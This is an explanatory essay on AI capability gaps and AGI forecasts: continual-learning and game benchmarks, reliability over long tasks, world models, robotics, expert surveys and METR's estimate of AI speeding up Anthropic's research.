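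Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much agents benefit from their own experience. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for some other goods. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of that budget it saves. Halfway through, the database changes and some of the agent's knowledge becomes wrong. The score is

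gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

where r₁ is the average reward when the system keeps its history, r₀ is its reward when it starts afresh on every question, and r_max is the highest possible reward. A system that saves 40% of its budget without a history and 55% with one has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

The best system tested, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 25.4% across the six tasks. 100% is not a realistic score, because even a perfect learner needs some queries before it knows anything. But the agents also made avoidable mistakes, such as keeping an early wrong belief after feedback contradicted it. The models date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

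The best system kept its whole history in context, without special memory software. When the same model had to keep notes instead, its gain fell to 18.2%. ACE, a system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons, had a gain of 8.6% and cost more to run than any other.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) suggest why in *Learn2Play Bench*. They wrote 20 text games with strange hidden rules, so that a model couldn't rely on what it already knew. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. In another, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 added a rule to its own instructions against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. An agent that keeps only conclusions like this loses the evidence that could correct them. Condensing experience sometimes helped, though, as two of the methods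 that do so beat the raw history when Opus 5 used them. The best results came from a harness that let the model decide when to look back at its history.

A model can keep everything in context for 40 questions, but a year of office work produces far more text than it can read at once. Developers are therefore still working on ways to store lessons outside the model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents with frozen weights that store lessons from feedback during deployment. Lessons gathered with one model also helped other models. People can't transfer their experience this way, and a company with thousands of agents might accept slower learning if the agents could share their lessons.

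### Reliability over long tasks

People who finish long projects still make mistakes along the way, but they notice most of them. Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that language models can't be reliable over long stretches because each step may introduce an error. If the chance of a fatal error is e at every step, the chance of getting through n steps is

(1 − e)^n

With e at 1%, a model completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

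The formula assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If the model corrects 99% of its errors, it completes the 1,000 steps about 90% of the time. Reasoning models and agents now find and fix many of their mistakes, which probably explains much of the growth in METR's time horizons since 2024.

Slips of this kind are only part of the problem. If an agent failed at a constant rate per hour of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. In METR's first results for GPT-5, it was less than a fifth (25 minutes against 137). GPT-5 failed some fairly short tasks every time and always succeeded at some longer ones, so it seems to have lacked particular abilities as well as made slips. More checking wouldn't help much with missing abilities.

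*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on professional tasks with five levels each. An agent has to pass each level to unlock the next, and later levels build on its earlier work. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. A constant 75% chance of passing each level would produce almost the same numbers (46% and 24%). This suggests that earlier levels did little to make agents better at later ones, though the later levels may also be harder, which could hide some improvement. Telling agents what they had got wrong and allowing one revision raised completion by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

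The training method makes this gap hard to close. Reinforcement learning on a week-long task gives a single reward after thousands of steps, and the reward doesn't identify which steps were good. Developers are trying rewards for intermediate results, and teams of agents that check each other's work. Both are easier in programming than in a field like management consulting, where it may take a year to find out whether the advice was good.

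### Learning from few examples

Current AI systems are trained on far more data than people learn from. Teenagers in Florida need 50 hours of supervised driving before they can get a licence. Waymo's software has driven over 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. At 30 miles an hour, the real miles alone would take 6.7 million hours, more than 130,000 times the teenager's practice. This overstates the gap, because Waymo's cars kept driving long after they could drive well, and the company wants them to be much safer than a new driver. But the gap is similar for language. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

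Part of the explanation is that training starts from random weights and changes them very slightly with each example, whereas evolution gives a child a better starting point. Children also choose what to look at and test their guesses by doing things, while a language model in its first stage of training is given whatever text comes next.

Once trained, though, a model can learn quickly within a session. Li and colleagues let people and agents play each of their games five or ten times. The table gives the scores, normalised across games.

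| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Improvement from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Mean of the five best people | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best person still had the highest peak. That does not show a large human advantage, since Opus 5.5 beat the mean of the five best people in every column, even though the researchers had picked those five for their high peaks. People were better at exploring, and tried more varied strategies, while agents tended to settle for one that partly worked.

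The gap has nearly closed for short text-based games. It remains for skills far from anything in the training data, and for turning a few examples into a lasting ability. Several start-ups are pursuing systems that learn by trial and error with no human text, but none has yet produced a general system that competes with the leading language models.

### Models of the physical world

Babies a few months old look longer at an object that seems to pass through a wall than at one that stops. They already have some expectations about how things move, which amount to a simple world model.

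Language models learned most of their physics from written descriptions, and they do well on text questions such as SimpleBench's question about ice cubes in a frying pan. They have done worse with video. In June 2025 Meta released IntPhys 2, a test that uses game-engine clips, some showing physically impossible events. People nearly always spotted the impossible events, while the models of the time did little better than chance. Newer models may do better.

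Predicting video is harder than predicting text because most of the detail is both unpredictable and unimportant. Nobody can say exactly how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's proposed solution is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the scene instead of the picture itself. One can write its training error as

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where x is the scene now, y is the scene a moment later and a is the action taken in between. E is a network that turns a scene into a list of numbers, and P predicts the later list from the earlier one. E can leave out the leaves and keep the position of the car. The danger is that E could reduce every scene to the same numbers, which would make the error zero and teach the system nothing, so the training procedure has to prevent that.

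Meta trained a version called V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. To control a robot arm, the model predicts the results of several possible movements and picks the one whose result is closest to a picture of the goal. Meta reported that the arm could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but Transformer notes that this kind of planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend it to the planning that office work requires. Google DeepMind is also building world models, but its models generate images.

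### Household work

A ten-year-old can clear a table in a house she has never visited, but as of 2026, 1X's robot NEO still needs a human operator for some of its chores. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the AI podcast host Dwarkesh (2025) argues that robot hardware must already be good enough, because people need very little training to do useful work with existing robots by remote control. He concludes that robots lack the ability to learn as people do, and points out that developers instead have to collect recordings from a thousand different homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes.

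He is probably right that learning is the main problem, but a robot's hands and sensors also limit how fast it can work, even with better software. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried the NEO robot in 2025, its human operator needed about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

Robots can't practise as easily as AlphaZero did, either, because they move in real time and break things, and simulators still handle rigid blocks better than wet cloth. The most promising approach takes a model that already understands words and pictures and trains it further to produce arm movements. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented such a model, π0.5, trained partly on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in around 100 homes. It could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though it made mistakes. The company chose the chores, and each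 took only minutes. Still, the result suggests that learning from the web can reduce the amount of robot data a model needs.

### The case against scaling

Scaling means improving models by adding weights, data and computation. Before leaving Meta in 2025, LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling ...". His reasons include his argument about errors, his case for JEPA, and his view that text carries too little information about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10^14 bytes in total. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person many thousands of years to read.

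One objection to LeCun's argument is that blind children grow up intelligent, so the visual data he counts can't be essential. He could answer that they get a rich stream of touch and sound instead. Bytes may also be the wrong unit, since a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation into a few megabytes.

The Decoder reports that LeCun, paraphrasing the psychologist Jean Piaget, also holds that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". This is close to Chollet's definition, and it is the part of LeCun's case that has held up least well. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the scores in Learn2Play Bench come from situations where the system doesn't already know what to do. LeCun could still point out that these models trained on a vast amount of human text.

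Melanie Mitchell doubts that cognitive intelligence can be separated from physical intelligence. Her 2021 essay *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain as one of four common fallacies. People understand many abstract ideas through bodily experience, as when they speak of a warm welcome or a rising price. If she is right, definitions of AGI that cover only "cognitive tasks" leave out something those tasks depend on.

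The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a problem for her view, because Claude has no body and it is hard to think of a more abstract achievement. Claude may have borrowed its concepts from people who do have bodies, but that would mean a system can get the benefit of a body second-hand, at least in mathematics. Her doubt has more force for jobs that combine thinking with handling things, such as nursing or plumbing.

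Many researchers shared these doubts in a survey for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of the 475 people surveyed, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, as TechSpot reported. The report's panel of 24 experienced researchers, led by Francesca Rossi, identified weaknesses in areas including long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past events and understanding of physical reality, according to The Decoder. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025) contrasted the survey with the confidence of company leaders, which many researchers considered marketing.

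The AAAI survey is now over a year and a half old and predates most of the results that impress people today. A newer poll by the publication Cybernews also found a sceptical majority, but a smaller one. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, after Astra's release but before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental discovery, 19.4% said present methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be.

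Nothing indicates that the poll's 103 respondents were a random sample, and even if they were, the margin of error would be nearly ten points either way. The answers are also slightly inconsistent, since 22.3% said AGI already exists, about three more people than said present methods are enough to build it. The two surveys also don't show that opinion has shifted, because they asked different people different questions. Someone could easily think that scaling alone won't work but that ordinary improvements will be enough without a fundamental discovery.

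### The case for present methods

People who trust present methods point to limits that critics predicted and models then passed. In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains anything so obvious. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Until the autumn of 2026, original proofs were a popular example of what models couldn't do. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) counts the Riemann proof among a burst of results within ten days in November, though it adds that people still set the agenda.

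This record should make anyone cautious about claiming that language models will never do something. It is weaker evidence that they will soon do everything, because people remember the failed predictions more than the ones that held up. For instance, Marcus has complained for years that models invent facts, and they still do. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he says he has heard for a quarter of a century that a little more data would solve the remaining problems.

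Scaling alone didn't remove all the old limits either. Reasoning models needed a new stage of training, and agents needed tools. Supporters reply that these additions extend the same method, since the underlying network is still a transformer that predicts text. Greg Brockman, who put himself at "70 to 80% there" in the spring of 2026, argues that the parts reinforce each other. A model with better initial training makes fewer mistakes when it later learns from its own attempts, which makes every later stage easier.

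The scores in Learn2Play Bench are some of the best evidence for this view. GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempts averaged 57.0, while those of Astra, OpenAI's newer model, averaged 76.2 with the same harness and the same way of storing experience. Astra was much better at learning from its notes. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed in training, so the improvement could have come from a new idea, but it didn't require weights that keep changing after release.

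AI companies pay experts large sums to build practice environments for web browsers, spreadsheets and other software. Dwarkesh argues that this is a waste of money if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He accepts that, for common tools, it is cheaper to teach a skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a typical job is specific to one company.

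His dilemma is slightly too simple, because a company that expects models to learn on the job in three years may still want to sell a spreadsheet agent this year. But he is right that the spending shows what models can't yet learn on their own.

Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind takes a position between the two camps in an essay on what comes after AGI. According to the summary in *Что будет после AGI*, he thinks current models are still limited in continual learning, modelling the world, making decisions and creating fundamentally new concepts. He reports no consensus on whether developers can fix this by improving existing designs or need new ones. The DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays by Google researchers, published the essay on 19 November 2026, according to IT之家's *成本狂降至 100 万分之一*. The institute says its essays reflect their authors' ideas, not Google's official view.

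The limit on new concepts is the hardest to test. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”* describes it as the question of whether models can invent abstractions or only recombine what they have read. Hassabis has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Mathematicians are still working through the Riemann proof, and it would be interesting to know how many of its ideas they consider new.

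Genewein's figures also show that "scaling" can mean different things. He estimates that the effective computation available for AI has grown at least tenfold a year. About 1.5-fold of this comes from cheaper chips, 2.5-fold from higher spending and 3-fold from more efficient algorithms, which multiply to about 11. The largest single contribution therefore comes from better methods. Someone who says that scaling will be enough may be counting on those improvements to continue, while a sceptic may be imagining today's algorithms on bigger computers, so both could be right.

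AI systems built with present methods might also help fill the gaps by discovering better methods. Dwarkesh finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability, after people have failed for most of a century. His objection is weaker now than when he wrote it, because in 2026 a model with the same limitation helped solve a mathematical problem that people had failed to solve for 167 years. But a computer could check that proof within a day, whereas researchers may have to let an agent work for months to find out whether a new learning method gives it lasting skills.

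## When do experts expect human-level AI, and why do they disagree?

In the spring of 2026, the median expert on one large panel expected AGI around 2050. That November, a small group of full-time forecasters said that AI would probably replace human AI researchers in 2027. The two groups were forecasting different milestones, which explains part of the gap. Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development, and a few companies hold most of the evidence on that.

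### Surveys of researchers since 2006

In July 2006, a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years since the workshop that gave AI its name. Participants answered a poll about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% said it would take more than fifty years, and another 41% said it would never happen.

A poll in 2012 and 2013 produced much earlier dates. The median estimates were a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075 (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). The poll's milestone was also far easier to reach than simulating every aspect of intelligence.

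Their sample was unusual. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, whose participants might be expected to favour early dates and were the most likely to reply. Only 29 were among the 100 most cited researchers in AI. But this had a modest effect on the result, since the conference group's median was 2040 and the most cited researchers' was 2050.

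In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 Fellows of the AAAI when they expected superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig were among those who replied. About two thirds of respondents said it was more than 25 years away, and a quarter said it would never happen. Most of these answers are compatible with the earlier poll, although Etzioni took them as a rebuttal of Bostrom. More than 25 years from 2016 means after 2041, and superintelligence is a harder target than doing most jobs as well as a typical person.

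AI Impacts has the most useful series of surveys, because it has asked almost identical questions since 2016. Its definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's.

| Survey | Answers analysed | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

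*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 participation figures, and Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site that reported on the latest round, gives the dates. Sandkühler and colleagues put the 2022 date at 2060, a year later than Portfolio does. The biggest change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Over the eight years between the first survey and the last, the date by which these researchers expected human-level AI moved 19 years earlier, and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. If human-level AI were always the same number of years away, as people sometimes joke, the date would have moved eight years later.

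AI Impacts published the latest results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The respondents answered three months after o1's release, before any AI had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A survey taken now would probably give an earlier date, but how much earlier is unknown.

A separate survey in 2019 illustrates how noisy such forecasts are. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance of AI reaching a slightly easier milestone, "every or almost every task", by 2060. The researchers also resurveyed some people who had answered in 2016. Their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, even though they now expected several nearer milestones sooner. The group was so small that this 14-year shift was not statistically significant.

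### How individual answers become one curve

Each researcher in these surveys gives only three points on a probability curve. AI Impacts randomly assigns them either the fixed-probabilities framing, in which they give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, or the fixed-years framing, in which they give the probability that it will exist by three stated dates.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes what happens next. Analysts fit a smooth probability distribution to each person's three points, then combine the distributions. AI Impacts has done this by taking a plain average:

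F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to HLMI existing by year t. The published 50% year is the year when F reaches one half.

An average forecast can hide a lot of disagreement. If one researcher in ten sees a 90% chance of HLMI by 2030 and the other nine see a 1% chance, the average is about 10%, even though none of them gave that estimate. Sandkühler and colleagues found that researchers in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. A confident minority could account for most of that figure, and AI Impacts reports that individual answers did differ widely.

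Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. People tend to give later dates when they assign probabilities to stated years than when they name years for stated probabilities, so AI Impacts averages over both versions. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the answers most. The December 2024 respondents who were asked about occupations put the 50% date for automating all of them at 2098, 56 years after the 50% date for HLMI.

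A response rate of 10% is less of a problem if the people who reply resemble those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers write to every author they can reach from six leading journals and conferences, describe the topic only vaguely and pay people to take part. They also looked up details of many people who had not replied in 2023, and found that women responded at about two thirds of the usual rate and people who had studied in Asia at 84% of it.

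Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier than average, so a representative sample of authors would probably have given a slightly earlier date. According to Portfolio, the latest survey also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. People at these companies probably expect earlier dates too. Neither bias is likely to have shifted the estimates by decades, though. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, recommends treating the results as rough estimates.

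### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from 20 April to 11 May. In the question, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

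The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The condition is easy to overlook. An 80% chance that it happens this century, and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, together give only a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, which would be around 2057. (This is rough, because it combines the medians of separate answers.)

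Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, estimate when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a system must do well on written questions and programming, pass a two-hour Turing test, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. The median forecast fell from the 2050s at the start of 2022 to the early 2030s by the end of 2024, and has stayed there since.

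Shane Legg of Google DeepMind said in November 2026 that he saw a 65% chance of "minimal AGI", the lower of his two standards, before 2028, up from 50% about a year earlier. Legg has been unusually consistent. He wrote in 2011 that he expected human-level AGI around 2028.

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research in that year. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought by 10 November that this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate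 all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats top professionals in all non-physical occupations, and most panelists agree | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | AI passes a set of tests, including assembling a model car | Median in the early 2030s |
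| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 66% say it exists or will within five years |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI does the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Automated researchers are worth more to a company than human ones | Probably in 2027 |

The Cybernews figure is the sum of three answers that Playtech reports: 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

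### Definitions and the people who answer

Some of the forecasts differ because they define AGI differently. Legg's standard is a typical person, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's is someone better than nine in ten professionals in each field. The institute also asks when most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, which may be years after the first system meets the definition.

But definitions alone can't explain the differences between the dates in the table. The AI Impacts milestone requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people, including physical work such as plumbing and surgery. It should come later than AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, which covers only non-physical work and lets machines cost up to five times as much as people. Yet the AI Impacts date is eight years earlier, or about 15 years earlier without the condition that AGI arrives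 this century. The AI Impacts respondents also answered 16 months sooner, before many of the most impressive results.

One likely reason is that the panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect more obstacles than people who build AI systems. Another is that panelists answer every month, which may make them think harder about what has to happen first. It's also possible that neither group's forecast is very reliable.

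Academic researchers have historical reasons to be careful about predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Such disappointments led to "AI winters", when the field got a bad reputation for promising too much. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) argues that academics then became much more cautious and came to prefer solid results to predictions. It also says that researchers now struggle to name a concrete task that AI surely won't do soon. Some of them expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, but seem to live exactly as they did before.

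People at AI companies have an incentive to predict early dates, because short timelines attract investors and staff. They also see new models months before anyone else. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an early prediction from them reflects salesmanship or better information.

### Can forecasters trust the trend?

Many forecasts that AGI will arrive soon start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's first paper on it, in 2025, led some readers to conclude that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the paper offered little evidence about AGI, and even counted against the most aggressive forecasts. That was reasonable when the time horizon was doubling every seven months. It has more recently doubled about every four months, which makes early dates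 easier to defend but doesn't show that a model that can complete long programming tasks could do most other jobs.

Small changes in the shape of the trend also change the forecast a lot. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours (one working week) and the next doubling takes about four months. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach a working year (2,000 hours) and a 40-year career (80,000 hours).

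| Pace of doubling | Months to a working year | Months to a career |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 18 | 27 |
| Every doubling takes four months | 23 | 44 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 29 | 74 |

If every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many of them fit into 40 months. The infinite time horizon isn't meant literally, but one could reasonably expect later doublings to come more easily, because a system that can manage a year-long project might already have most of the skills needed for a ten-year one.

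In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) regard this as one of two huge weaknesses of forecasts based on time horizons. The other is that nobody knows what horizon, if any, would be long enough to automate programming at an AI company. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the company's programmers, although estimates of the speedup must rely partly on the programmers' own reports.

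Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves, some straight and some bending upward, to earlier data on four measures of AI capabilities and checks how well each curve predicts later data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. This supports the view that progress can speed up after a new idea. It is weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating, since reasoning models may have been a one-time advance.

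### Will AI speed up AI research?

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, is the strongest reason to expect progress to keep accelerating. Whether it leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

A simple model makes the condition precise. Suppose that each time the total research done so far doubles, AI software becomes 2^r times as good. Suppose also that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its quality. Each doubling of the total then takes

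2^(1 − r)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer, so progress slows down even though machines do all the work. Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. The model also leaves out the computation that experiments need, which AI researchers can't get just by thinking faster.

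For now, AI does only part of the research, and the companies have tried to measure how much it helps. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. For example, if research output depends equally on code and on everything else, as in a common economic model with two inputs, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

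The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before 2025. If models write longer code than people would, or code that nobody would have paid a person to write, eight times as many lines are worth much less than eight times as much. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Anthropic has also rated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

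METR's study of Anthropic is stronger evidence than any of these claims because METR is outside the company. It examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was uncertain.

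In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were accurate, and if research depended only on people's work, Anthropic should have been progressing about 12 times as fast. One explanation for why it wasn't is that a shortage of computing power or some other bottleneck holds the company back. Another is that people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

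METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

METR's own number is also open to doubt. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent period look faster. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).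 He agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. One might otherwise suspect the company of exaggerating, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it free access to their models.

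The result surprised well-informed people. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Lifland and colleagues responded by looking at only those runs of their model that matched METR's estimate. In the median of these runs, the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. They were right to change their minds, but their method relies on a small fraction of runs that were very unlikely under the model, and those may contain strange combinations of assumptions. The simpler methods don't independently confirm the result,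 because most of them also use figures from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of what went wrong with the model highly preliminary.

In Ramez Naam's figures from OpenAI, by contrast, progress on real research tasks lagged well behind METR's trend. Both findings could be right. AI might help Anthropic raise its scores on well-specified tasks while making less difference to research that is harder to specify. The two companies may also differ.

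Even if METR's estimate is exactly right, it does not determine when human-level AI will arrive. Suppose the experts who said 2050 had assumed no help from AI. A permanent 1.7-fold speed-up would shorten the remaining 24 years to about 14 and move the date to 2040. Human-level AI would arrive in 2027 or 2028 only if the speed-up kept growing or if much less work remained than those experts think.

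Lifland and colleagues believe both. One of their extrapolations assumes no further acceleration but still has the superhuman researcher arriving by the end of 2027, because it treats current models as already close to a good human researcher at judging what to investigate. METR can't confirm this, since it reports that AI still helps mostly as an assistant. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

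### How accurate have past forecasts been?

The dates forecast for HLMI are still in the future, so the only way to check the surveys is against smaller milestones. AI Impacts included 32 of these in its 2016 survey and added more later. The table shows six, which were not chosen at random.

| Milestone | Survey | 50% year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Achieved around 2023 |
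| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | Achieved in 2025 on past problems |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Still slower than people in 2025 |
| Drive a truck | 2016 | 2027 | Driverless on a few Texas routes since 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2023 | 2045 | Arguably achieved in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Achieved in September 2026 |

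Researchers greatly overestimated how long AI would take to solve a major mathematical problem. VentureBeat reported in early 2024 that they expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in 27 years, but it took less than three. Even if people were already close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, or a human expert steered Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, that would not account for an error of 24 years.

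They did much better on physical tasks, and were too optimistic about laundry. Hanson's respondents had a similar record on language and robotics.

Superforecasters, who have a proven record on other subjects, also underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while experts gave 8.6%. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

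The institute's more recent forecasts have also become outdated quickly. In April and May 2026, its experts expected the longest task that AI completes 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The same experts expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. According to a second-hand account of METR's November update, the best models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a person a working week. If that is right, and the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, then it is already around eight hours.

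For definitions of human-level AI limited to cognitive work, it is reasonable to guess that the forecast dates are also decades too late, though mathematics may be a poor guide to jobs where a computer can't check the answer. The case is much weaker for HLMI, because its date depends on whichever task takes longest.

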